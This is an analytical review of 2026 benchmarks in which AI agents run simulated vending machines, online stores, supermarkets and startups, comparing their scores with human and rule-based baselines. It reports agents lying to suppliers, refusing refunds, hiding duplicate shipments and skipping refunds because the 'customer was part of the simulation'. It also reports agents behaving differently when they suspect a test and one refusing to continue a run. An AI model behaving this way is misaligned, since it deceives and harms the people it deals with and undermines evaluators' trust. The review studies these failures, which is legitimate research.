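Scoring is simpler than in the original. Under its instructions, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so the hoarding that helped Sonnet's best run there would now lower its score. A good agent should let its stock run down in the final weeks, and it must collect the cash from the machine.

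Among the first models tested, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 and GPT-5.1 about $1,500. Much of the difference arose because Gemini 3 Pro kept searching until it found suppliers with reasonable prices, while GPT-5.1 relied on the suppliers it had and often paid too much.

Purchase prices still mattered as scores rose. By September 2026, the ten best models averaged between $7,343 and $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. The steady tool use suggests that the collapses of early 2025 have become rare among the leaders, so their scores are now more likely to be limited by ordinary decisions that earn too little.

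### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon Labs' estimate of roughly $63,000 assumes that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days. That comes to $62,212, or $62,712 with the starting $500. The other 63 days presumably allow for finding suppliers and learning what sells. The estimate also assumes that the agent can bargain prices down by about half.

No one has earned this amount or, as far as anyone has reported, played Vending-Bench 2 for a full year. The figure is better understood as a calculation by people who know how the simulation works than as a measure of skilled human performance, which is how Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, treats it.

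The number of good days has the least effect on the total. If an agent needed another month to get started, it would lose about $6,200, or a tenth of the total.

The $206 a day is harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best average in September 2026, made about $41 a day over the whole year. In Sonnet's best run in the original simulation, it recorded selling 6 to 7 cans a day of Red Bull, which it called its top source of revenue. If all twelve slots sold that well, the machine would sell about 78 items a day. To make $206, it would have to sell each item for $2.67 more than it cost. Sonnet was buying Red Bull at $1.95, so it would have had to charge $4.62 without losing customers. Demand may be higher in Vending-Bench 2, and some products have better margins than Red Bull, but the estimate still requires nearly every slot to do very well.

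Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes several of the models' emails, so the half-price assumption can be compared with prices they actually paid. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then falsely told a second supplier that it already paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which was 26% less than the model had been paying.

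A later model, Claude Fable 5.2, paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Paying the lower price would have cut the cost of those goods by 29%. Savings of about a quarter therefore seem realistic for an agent that already has a tolerable supplier. Halving the price is more plausible when the first quote is far too high. Grok 4.7, for instance, received a quote of $2.55 for Coke, though perhaps for a larger size than Opus 5.5's sodas.

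The total is very sensitive to this assumption. On a drink that sells for $3.00, an agent makes $2.00 if it pays $1.00 wholesale, but only $1.00 if it pays $2.00. If the agent can't get the discount and most products resemble this one, $206 a day becomes $103 and the year's total falls to about $31,600. The highest average that 新智元 reported in November 2026 was $16,484, for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is 26% of Andon Labs' estimate but 52% of the lower figure of $31,600.

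If the number of items sold were also half of what the estimate requires, the total would be about $16,050, which Gemini 4 Carbon has already passed. So the gap disappears only if both corrections apply. Applying both is probably too pessimistic, since models still make obvious mistakes such as overpaying by 40%. But the estimate doesn't show that a competent person would beat the best models. A few full-year human runs would be feasible and much more informative.

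### Few runs and no maximum

The leaderboard averages five runs per model, or six for the models Andon Labs tested in September 2026. That is enough to tell a very good model from a poor one, but not to rank models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5 ranked one place above Claude Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard listed margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 on their averages.

Larger differences can be uncertain too, depending on what the ± means. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± $1,074, which is $4,333 more than Opus 5. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the lead is about four times its standard error and almost certainly real. If they are standard errors, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

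More runs would reduce the uncertainty, but they are expensive. One simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, so going from five runs to twenty would bring the total for GPT-6 Astra to about $16,200.

Petersson said the team doubted its own benchmark when Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. They then read in Anthropic's system card that the company had removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills. This makes it more likely that the lower score reflected a real difference between the models, though it doesn't prove that the removal caused the drop.

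Because the score has no maximum, Backlund and Petersson would consider the test solved once models "consistently understand and leverage the underlying rules of the simulation" and their runs vary little. This standard does not specify how much money would count as consistent success.

It is hard to tell from a final balance how an agent reached it. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with several vending sites, criticizes final outcomes in general for this reason and adds separate measures for different parts of the work. A Vending-Bench agent that overpays for cola and one that lets the machine stand empty could finish with the same balance, even though they would need different fixes. Andon Labs partly makes up for this by reading the agents' emails and reasoning.

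### Gaming the simulation

Vending-Bench scores an agent only on its bank balance, so the agent can raise its score in ways that would get a real shop into trouble. In the September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused refunds, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. All three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

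Some of the money in these scores therefore comes from misconduct, and a real supplier might have checked the story or stopped selling to the agent. But a high score doesn't require lying. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than all three.

The sales model may be easier to exploit than a real market. Its form has been public since February 2025, so newer AI models can learn about it from their training data. In the original version, a language model also set the hidden values for each product, and another language model might guess those better than it could guess real customers' tastes.

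Knowing the formula hasn't been enough to win so far. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, yet it came twelfth, with $9,628. According to 新智元, the model suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also negotiated poorly and had trouble keeping track of things.

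Recognising the simulation can also make an agent less careful to treat customers fairly. A slide from Petersson's talk, reproduced by AI Engineer, shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customer was "part of the simulation anyway". A model could therefore score low because it is too suspicious to trade, or high because it doesn't think it can hurt anyone.

Andon Labs has responded to these problems by making the simulation more like a real business and by testing models in real businesses as well. Petersson also proposes copying a real business's records and letting the agent continue from there in a simulation. He reports that models given such a history showed much less suspicion that they were being tested, especially in the first few turns.

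Andon Labs had not published the benchmark's code as of May 2026, so outsiders can't easily measure how much an agent could gain by exploiting the sales formula. The elizaOS project, which develops open-source software for agents, has rebuilt the original version from the paper. With such a copy, researchers could give the formula to one agent but not another and compare their earnings.

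## Simulated shops and online stores

Four simulations from 2026 have many more products than a twelve-slot vending machine and take much of their data from real shops and marketplaces. Three of them include a baseline that someone has actually run. In MerchantBench, by Shi and colleagues, a model runs an online store that holds no stock. Business Arena, by Pan and colleagues, simulates cross-border wholesale trade. RetailBench, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, puts models in charge of a supermarket. In E-Commerce Bench, a model can run up to four online stores at once.

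| Simulation | Simulated days | Models and runs | Starting money | Best model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | 365 | 8 models, 2 harnesses, 3 runs each | RMB 3,000 | RMB 59,460 | Three novices: RMB 217,610 |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues | 30 | 15 models, 10 runs each | $80,000 | $188,488 | Best of six strategies: $436,195 |
| RetailBench, Zhang and colleagues | 180 | 7 models, best run of each | 30,000 | 24,351 | Rule that sees hidden data: 131,510 |
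| *E-Commerce Bench* | 365 | 18 models, 5 runs each | ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,425 | None on the leaderboard |

The four simulators are not fully independent. Researchers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba worked on three of them, and researchers at its affiliate Ant Group worked on RetailBench. *E-Commerce Bench* tests Qwen models, among others, and comes from the Alibaba team that develops them. But the simulators have different rules, so a failure that appears in several of them is unlikely to be caused by the rules of any one.

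### How three novices beat every model

A MerchantBench store uses drop shipping. When a customer orders something, the store immediately buys it from a supplier and has it sent to the customer. The money from the sale arrives up to a week after delivery, so a store that grows quickly can run out of cash. The model can offer up to 50 products at a time, chosen from 98,843 on the wholesale site 1688, each with a year of real demand data. The model gets a turn every 12 simulated hours, or 730 turns in the year.

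Sales of a product depend on its demand that day, the price, the store's rating and how visible the listing is. A new listing starts at 20% of full visibility and takes 14 days to reach 100%. After that, visibility declines according to

visibility = 0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−0.0092 × days since the peak).

It falls to half after about 88 days, and a product listed on the first day and left alone ends the year at about 14%. A store therefore has to keep replacing its products even if nothing goes wrong. The model's instructions describe the slow start but not the decline.

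The three people did this all year. They filled their shelves about as well as the best model did, with 49.1 products on average against 49.6 for Qwen3.7-Max under the Hermes harness, but they sold nearly five times as much:

| Player | Orders | Profit per order | Orders with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three novices | 9,442 | RMB 23 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 1,929 | RMB 29 | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 3,251 | RMB 15 | 9.2% |

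The people won mainly by offering products that more customers wanted. Margins didn't explain their win, and they had more problem orders than GPT-5.6 Sol. Shi and colleagues ranked the catalogue by demand in each month. The people's average product was at the 56th percentile in June and above the 80th in December and January. The models improved less or less consistently, and the products chosen by the simple fixed rule stayed near the middle of the ranking all year.

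The people also changed what they sold as they became richer. The average cost of their products was RMB 43 to 53 in each of the first three months and RMB 59 to 91 in each of the last three. When an expensive experiment failed, they went back to cheaper, faster-selling goods. Three of the models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6) stayed at roughly the same prices all year, although they too began with little cash and later had more.

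The people made many more tool calls than the best-earning model, but effort alone clearly doesn't close the gap in earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol in the bare loop made 7,257 calls, close to the people's 8,311, and even in its quietest 30 days it used the store's tools in 99.4% of its turns. It finished with RMB 40,890, which is 19% of what the people averaged. More activity did go with higher earnings across the 16 combinations of model and harness. The people seem to have been better at choosing products.

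### Strategies written by experts

Only MerchantBench has human players. In Business Arena, Pan and colleagues wrote six complete strategies, each meant to resemble a recognisable kind of trader, and ran them through the same interface as the models. The best strategy made $436,195, and the others made about $260,000, $170,000, $164,000, $144,000 and $127,000.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, averaged $188,488 and beat four of the six expert strategies. But 12 of the 15 models averaged less than the weakest strategy, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5) kept their starting capital in all ten runs.

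The two strategies that beat every model bought 52 and 26 different products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro bought 7 and GPT-5.6 Sol bought 8. The strategies kept 73% of revenue after product, shipping and tariff costs, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol sold 94% of its stock and the leading strategy only 61%, which suggests the model priced its products too low. Buying many products isn't enough by itself, since one of the weaker strategies bought 48 and made only $127,000, with a margin of 58%.

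### A supermarket that must pay rent

RetailBench uses sales records from Dominick's, an American grocery chain. The agent chooses which of 96 products to stock, with room for 40 on the shelves, and buys each from one of five suppliers that differ in price, quality and delivery time. These decisions affect one another. Cheap, low-quality goods lead to returns and bad reviews, which reduce later sales, and a product that sells slowly may expire.

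The store starts with 30,000 and pays rent of 600 a day, so the starting money covers 50 days of rent. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, chosen primarily by how long the store survived. Even in these runs, four of the seven models lasted just 58 to 73 days. Kimi K2.6 lasted 130 days. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached day 180, and both finished with less money than they started with.

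The baseline is a fixed rule that can read data hidden from the models, so it is closer to an upper bound than a fair comparison. GPT-5.5 finished with 19% of the rule's net worth, but rent, which comes to 108,000 over 180 days, exaggerates the difference. Before rent, GPT-5.5 earned roughly half as much as the rule (about 102,000 versus about 210,000). The hidden data accounts for part of the remaining gap, but the benchmark can't show how much.

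### Four ways a store declines

Shi and colleagues read the models' traces to find out what went wrong during the year, and describe four patterns.

*Agents stop acting.* Qwen3.7-Max in the bare loop was active in 68% of its turns in the first quarter of the year and 23% in the last. In one Kimi K2.6 run under Hermes, the model concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, although useful actions were still available. It did nothing to the store in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. This resembles the early Vending-Bench collapses, except that no dramatic event set it off.

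An agent may keep working but only react to alerts. As Qwen3.7-Max made fewer tool calls, the share spent checking for supplier problems grew from 14% to 34%. It seldom looked for new products, changed prices or investigated why a product wasn't selling. Since visibility declines with age, a store run this way shrinks even if the agent handles every alert correctly.

*Some models don't act on delayed feedback.* A product can sell well for a week before the refunds start. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected listings unchanged after customers got refunds, and Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further. In the runs the researchers examined, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced the problem to a listing and replaced it. After removing the bad product, the people also searched with similar keywords so that they could sell the same customers a better version.

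*False beliefs get into memory.* In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. In the simulation, each product has its own demand. The model kept acting on this belief, and its shelf shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max recorded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty slots although 83 days remained, and noticed the mistake only after the supposed last day had passed.

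The traces show that these patterns occur, but not how much money each one costs. The patterns also overlap. Opus 4.8's shrinking shelf is an example of a false belief, but it has the same result as narrowed attention. The gap between agents and humans can't come only from agents that gave up, because GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active and still earned a fifth of the human result.

### Tracing lost profit to a decision

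Business Arena can put a monetary value on some decisions. Its simulator records every movement of money and goods, so Pan and colleagues can trace a finished order back to the supplier the model chose, the price it set and the information it looked up beforehand. They then link the order's profit or loss to those actions.

Pricing depends mainly on the landed cost, the full cost of getting a product to the customer, including freight, tariffs and selling fees. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash worked out this cost for a product bound for Brazil and made a margin of 31.5%, but underestimated delivery costs for another product and sold it at a margin of −37%. Neither margin would be visible from the final balance. In one run by MiniMax M2.5, which finished last, the model's pricing program charged the same price in every country, although the model had noted that costs differed, and 98 of its 142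 orders sold for less than their landed cost.

The models made two opposite kinds of sourcing mistakes. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting capital in stock while the shop paid $200 a day in overheads. MiniMax M3 spent more, but it chose products poorly and sold only 30% of its stock.

Recovery matters because nearly every agent makes a bad purchase at some point. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped the script running the shop, sold off the slow products at a loss, paused its advertising and wrote a new pricing program with safe margins. GLM-5.2 recognised that advertising on one route was losing money, but it kept restarting the campaign after stopping it.

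Customer service had surprisingly little to do with the final ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of the enquiries it answered into sales and came seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed only 57%, often with template replies that didn't answer the question, and came first. A set of controlled comparisons explains why. Pan and colleagues ran fixed strategies that differed in one skill, and measured how much more the competent version earned than the better of two bad ones:

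| Skill | Extra final net worth |
|---|---|
| Choosing products using evidence of demand | $63,600 |
| Setting prices that cover the full cost | $50,300 |
| Taking tariffs into account | $25,900 |
| Checking market events before investing | $6,600 |
| Giving buyers specific, accurate replies | $5,600 |

Breaking the rules cost much more than poor service. Some products need a permit in some countries, and the fine for the kth sale without one is

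fine = max($500, 15% of the order) × min(k, 5).

Ten small illegal sales cost $20,000, a quarter of the starting capital. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning and reasoned that it had to get the missing certificate, but it never used the tools to check the requirements or apply for it. It committed 34 violations and paid $80,000.

These fines explain part of the ninefold spread between the best and worst models. For the six lowest-ranked models, average fines equal between 62% and 101% of the average loss. Adding the fines back raises the lowest average from about $21,000 to $66,000 and shrinks the spread to about threefold. This correction is rough because permits also cost money and an agent could have invested the cash it lost. In dollars, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrinks only from about $168,000 to $125,000, so most of it has other causes, such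 as poor sourcing and pricing. The leading models paid almost nothing in fines, so fines don't explain why they fall short of the best strategy.

Tracing an order back can show where money was lost, but not what would have happened after a different choice. To test alternatives, Pan and colleagues can save the whole state of a run, including the model's context and files, and continue it several times. With Qwen 3.8 Max Preview, they repeatedly made six continuations and kept the best two. The final result was $108,878 when they chose every five simulated days and $93,111 when they chose every day. The lower figure is about the same as the best of six separate runs with the same total budget ($93,268). This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that a day's results are a poor guide to whether a decision was good.

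### Choosing suppliers and bargaining with them

In RetailBench, an agent can see a supplier's price but has to infer quality from returns and reviews. Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest of the five suppliers 55.6% of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. Customers returned between 6% and 13% of what the models sold, compared with 2% under the fixed rule. The best quality isn't always the most profitable choice, but such high return rates suggest that the models gave too much weight to price.

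Agents can gather the important evidence and still make too little use of it. Zhang and colleagues checked whether an agent had consulted all the important kinds of evidence before it ordered or changed a price. GPT-5.5 had done so for 97% of these actions and Grok 4.3 for none. Yet GPT-5.5's prices were on average 18% away from the estimated best price, compared with 2% for the fixed rule.

*E-Commerce Bench* tests how agents deal with suppliers much more rigorously. It has 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent, and every purchase involves bargaining. An agent can't talk these suppliers into an absurd price, as it might in Vending-Bench, because a program with fixed rules decides each offer, concession and refusal, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Suppliers bargain harder when an agent concedes quickly.

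One of these suppliers quotes ¥149.81 for a product that sells for ¥199.75, and will secretly go as low as ¥101.27. The benchmark scores a deal by how far the agent gets from the selling price down to that floor:

score = (selling price − agreed price) / (selling price − floor).

Accepting the first quote scores (199.75 − 149.81) / (199.75 − 101.27) = 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7, the best bargainer, averaged 0.81, equivalent to paying about ¥120 for this product. Kimi K2.6, the worst, averaged 0.60, or about ¥141. On average, every model therefore bargained the price below the first quote, but none came close to the floor.

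An agent buys the same things from the same suppliers throughout the year, so it has many chances to improve. To test for learning, the researchers measured how much each repeat order cost above the lowest price the agent had already got from that supplier. They then compared the result with the same prices in random order. A score of 1 means that experience made no difference, and a lower score means that prices came down over time. Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, so on average their repeat orders exceeded their earlier lowest price by more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order. The researchers can't tell whether the agents lost the old price when the harness trimmed their history, failed to write it down, or wrote it down and didn't use it. The agents made little use of their notes, which accounted for 2.1% of all tool calls.

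Some fraudulent suppliers overcharge from the start. Others bargain honestly and then deliver only 60% to 70% of the goods, or deliver defective ones. Customers take three to seven days to return a product, so an agent can reorder before defects show up in its returns. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent bought 12 smartphones, sold four, and checked for returns before reordering. It found none, praised the supplier's "clean return history" and offered a higher price for 20 more. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones it had sold.

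In this case the agent did check, but it drew a reasonable conclusion too early. Repeated deals with fraudulent suppliers are harder to excuse. Of 1,141 agreements with such suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of deals late in the year than early on.

Fraud didn't determine which model earned the most, however. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% of its purchasing money with fraudulent suppliers and still finished far ahead, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent 0.1% with them and came eighth. Most of the scams deliver something the agent can sell, so an agent that takes risks on suppliers can absorb the loss if it trades enough.

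Running out of cash was more dangerous. Revenue stays locked for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. A run ends after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance, which happened in ten of the 90 runs. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. On 66 of the 177 mornings when an agent's account was overdrawn, the agent already had enough money in its platform wallet to cover the shortfall but hadn't withdrawn it.

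Fixed rules also mean that two runs with the same actions end with exactly the same money, so no model gets an easier market than another. The models' behaviour still varies from run to run, as do the suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times. Qwen3.7-Max finished its five runs with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790, a range so wide that five runs give only a rough estimate of its average.

### What the harness changes

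MerchantBench is the only one of the four that allows a proper comparison of harnesses. The Hermes harness raised the average result by about half. Hermes lets a model write code, but this does not fully explain the gain. GLM-5.2 never ran any code and still earned 64% more under Hermes, and Qwen3.7-Max nearly tripled its assets although it hardly used the feature. GPT-5.6 Sol did use code, pricing 50 products for its opening range with a formula that charged the larger of 1.7 times the cost and the cost plus RMB 6.

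A wider range of products is a more likely explanation. The average number of products on sale rose from 35 in the bare loop to 44 under Hermes. Four models added nine or more products each, and their final assets rose by between 64% and 188%. The other four barely changed the number of products they sold, and their final assets ranged from a 4% fall to a 42% rise. Hermes also lets a model save and reuse a procedure, which happened in 17 of 24 runs and may have helped models keep restocking. The link between product range and assets is only a correlation across eight models, but it is plausible given how MerchantBench listings fade.

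Zhang and colleagues tried three harnesses in RetailBench: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one that had the model reflect on its earlier behaviour, and one that separated planning from execution. They report only the best run per model, so averages can't be compared. Among the six models that ran under more than one harness, the simple loop produced the best run for three, the planning harness for two and the reflection harness for one. These results don't show that a more elaborate harness reliably helps.

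### Shared failures and conflicting rankings

The clearest recurring failure is that agents attend to too little of the business. In MerchantBench, their product ranges shrank and they only responded to alerts. In Business Arena, the leading models bought 7 or 8 products, while the best strategies bought dozens. In RetailBench, the agents handled between one and eight products a day, while the fixed rule handled 38. The agents also overlooked at least a third of the products that were selling best or had run out. In E-Commerce Bench, fewer than 1% of tool calls changed a price, and half the models averaged under three such calls in a year.

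In all four, agents also fail to act on late or indirect evidence, whether it comes as refunds, returns, fines or short deliveries. Difficulty working out which decision caused which result could explain only part of this, since DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly identified why it was being fined and still failed to act.

Fewer benchmarks show models giving up. *E-Commerce Bench* found that growth slowed after the first quarter but did not keep slowing towards the end of the year. Bankruptcy depends heavily on the simulation's rules and is common where a store must pay high rent or wait to be paid.

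Six models appear in MerchantBench, Business Arena and *E-Commerce Bench*, and their order among themselves is fairly consistent:

| Model | MerchantBench, bare loop | MerchantBench, Hermes | Business Arena | *E-Commerce Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
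| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The order in Business Arena is exactly the same as in MerchantBench's bare loop, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. So these simulations probably measure something in common. (*E-Commerce Bench* ran GLM-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and the table uses the better one. With the other it would be fifth.)

Qwen3.7-Max is the exception, but its first place under Hermes is uncertain. It averaged only RMB 6,500 more than GPT-5.6 Sol over three runs, and its results varied by 55% of their average. There is also little sign that Alibaba's benchmarks favour Alibaba's models. Qwen3.7-Max came twelfth of 15 in Business Arena and thirteenth of 18 in *E-Commerce Bench*. The newer Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came fifth in *E-Commerce Bench*, behind four American models. However, it had the best score on the measure of learning that its own developers designed,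 so that result deserves an outside check.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank differs most between the two benchmarks. It was first in Business Arena and fourteenth in *E-Commerce Bench*, where two of its five runs went bankrupt. For the thirteen models that appear in both, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is about 0.7.

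The rules on cash may be the reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro invested more aggressively than any other model in Business Arena, where an agent that overspends can take out a loan or sell its stock back for 85% of what it paid. In *E-Commerce Bench*, liquidated stock brings in 10%, and ten overdrawn days end the business, so aggressive investment that succeeds in Business Arena could ruin the shop.

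## Simulated startups

A startup founder may wait months to discover a mistake, because money spent on the product or on winning a client's trust takes a long time to pay off, whereas a shopkeeper who buys faulty phones finds out within a couple of weeks, when customers return them. Two simulations from 2026 put models in the founder's position. In CEO-Bench, by Chen and colleagues at Princeton University, an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days. In YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, it runs a small contracting firm for one simulated year. Neither includes hiring, so the decisions with delayed results are about products, prices and clients.

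### A company whose customers decide once a month

NovaMind, the company in CEO-Bench, sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The score is the cash left on day 500.

The agent manages NovaMind by writing Python scripts, which can call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables covering areas such as subscriptions, support tickets and advertising results. The agent can take any number of actions before it moves the simulation forward by a week. The harness then clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

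For each subscription plan, the agent sets the price, usage limit and service quality. It also decides how much to spend on advertising, product development, research, server capacity and support, and it can direct much of this spending at particular customer groups. It negotiates contracts with business customers and can post on a simulated social network.

The simulation has 26 customer groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. The agent never sees how much customers would pay, how good a product they expect, or how satisfied they are, so it has to infer these from cancellations, complaints and sales.

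Ordinary customers review their subscription every 30 days. They keep a plan if it is within their budget and

perceived quality ≥ quality required at the current price.

Customers require higher quality at higher prices. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a customer paying $25 a month requires a quality of 0.60 and perceives the product's quality as 0.65. A competitor then launches something better, and the customer's requirement rises to 0.70. The customer will now cancel, but perhaps not for four weeks, and until then the database shows a paying subscriber.

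Claude Opus 4.8 had this problem on a large scale in its best run. On day 231, it wrote a script that counted roughly 16,000 subscriptions due for renewal in a single week. Customers had cancelled 85% of them.

Competitors also respond to what the agent does. A competitor's product launch can cancel out a random 20% to 50% of the general improvements NovaMind has built up. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. The agent sees figures on the economic cycle only after a delay.

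### Two very different sets of results

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and reported its best run. Their first results, from June 2026, looked much better for the leading models than the revised ones do:

| Player | Best run, June | Best run, revised | Bankruptcies, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
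| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.42 million | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.39 million | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.30 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |

In June, three models beat the fixed rule. In the revised results, none do.

It isn't clear what changed. The rule's score matches the June table, reproduced in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), to the dollar, so either the market stayed the same or nobody ran the rule again. Chance probably contributed, since a best-of-three figure can vary a lot, but the three June leaders all fell by more than 70%. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that one of Fable 5's June runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the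 other two.

The revised results cover 16 models. Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Nine others survived at least once but lost money, and four went bankrupt every time. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million in its best run but finished it with $33,000.

Reporting the best run overstates the typical performance of models that take big risks. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $3.8 million, about a quarter of the rule's result. Fable 5 averaged at most $8.4 million, because one of its three runs failed and neither of the others made more than $12.6 million.

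The three profitable runs also went very differently. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished with money in the bank but no customers. Opus 4.8 attracted many early but had lost them all by the middle of the run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420.

Chen and colleagues also tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding harnesses made by the models' developers. Both models acted less often per simulated day and earned less than they did in the simple harness. The researchers suspect that the coding harnesses' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, caused the drop. If so, instructions that help an agent write code could make it worse at running a company.

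### The fixed rule that beat them

The rule uses no language model. It works as follows:

1. At the start, set the prices of three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month, with fixed usage limits, and never change them.
2. Aim all targeted spending at one customer group, labelled S1.
3. While cash is above $100,000, spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for S1 and $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20, spend another $750 a day on advertising to S1.
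4. Spend 5 cents per subscriber per day on operations, with a minimum of $100 a day.
5. Each week, move server capacity by at most one level towards the cheapest one that recent usage would fill to no more than 80%.

This is a large bet on one group. If no customers came, the rule would reach its $100,000 limit by about day 130, even without server costs. The spending also has diminishing returns, because the simulator makes the daily gain from targeted development proportional to ln(1 + spending / $5,000). Doubling the $6,000 would increase the gain by only 55%.

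The stronger models also put a larger share of their development money into improvements for particular groups. The share was 88% for Fable 5, 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. Under the rule, the share is 97%. These figures come from each model's best run, so they can't show that targeting caused the difference in performance, but it is plausible because competitors copy general improvements.

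The rule's success casts some doubt on the idea that models lag because markets change. The rule adjusts little apart from server capacity and support. It doesn't take account of complaints or respond to competitors, yet it earned more than agents that could do both.

Competition makes the task harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better. But the rule would presumably have done better too, so competition doesn't explain the gap between the model and the rule.

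### Is the rule a fair comparison?

The rule advertises in the channel that the simulator's own table lists as best for S1, while an agent has to work out the best channel from its sales records. This advantage is probably small. Random guessing would put 20% of the money in the best channel, which implies five channels. An agent could test them by splitting $750 a day among them for two weeks, for a total of $10,500, or about 1% of its starting cash. It might need longer to get a clear answer, because the number of new customers varies at random.

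How Chen and colleagues chose the rule's settings matters more. They tried 24 combinations of prices, target groups, spending levels and cash limits, ran each for the full 500 days, and kept the best. They used the same random seed (the number that determines the simulation's chance events) as for the models, so the winning settings may suit those particular events unusually well. The models had no such chance to tune their approach, although they did benefit from best-of-three scoring. It would be fairer to choose the settings on some seeds and report the average result on others.

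The designers also knew which groups to try. All 24 combinations target S1 from the start, and the only other group any of them tries is S3. A newcomer facing 26 groups would have no obvious reason to start with S1, or to know that general improvements are easier to copy.

However, the rule leaves many of the agents' options unused. It offers no discounts, does no market research and does not negotiate with business customers, who account for 71% of revenue in the designers' estimate of the most the company could earn. It also seems not to have come close to failing, since raising its cash limit from $100,000 to $300,000 did not change the result.

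I think the comparison fairly shows that a simple plan could earn $15 million in this market. It is a poor guide to what a competent person would earn, because the people who wrote the plan had also built the market and tested the plan on it. Unlike MerchantBench, CEO-Bench has no human players.

The designers' estimate of the maximum, $2.2 billion, is much less useful. It assumes that NovaMind wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices they will accept, and multiplies the result by 0.49 to allow for practical difficulties. The plan behind it starts ten research projects on the first day at a total cost of $9.2 million, but the company has only $1 million. The rule reached only 0.7% of this maximum, but that figure is a poor guide to how much better a real strategy could do.

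### Eight employees and six clients

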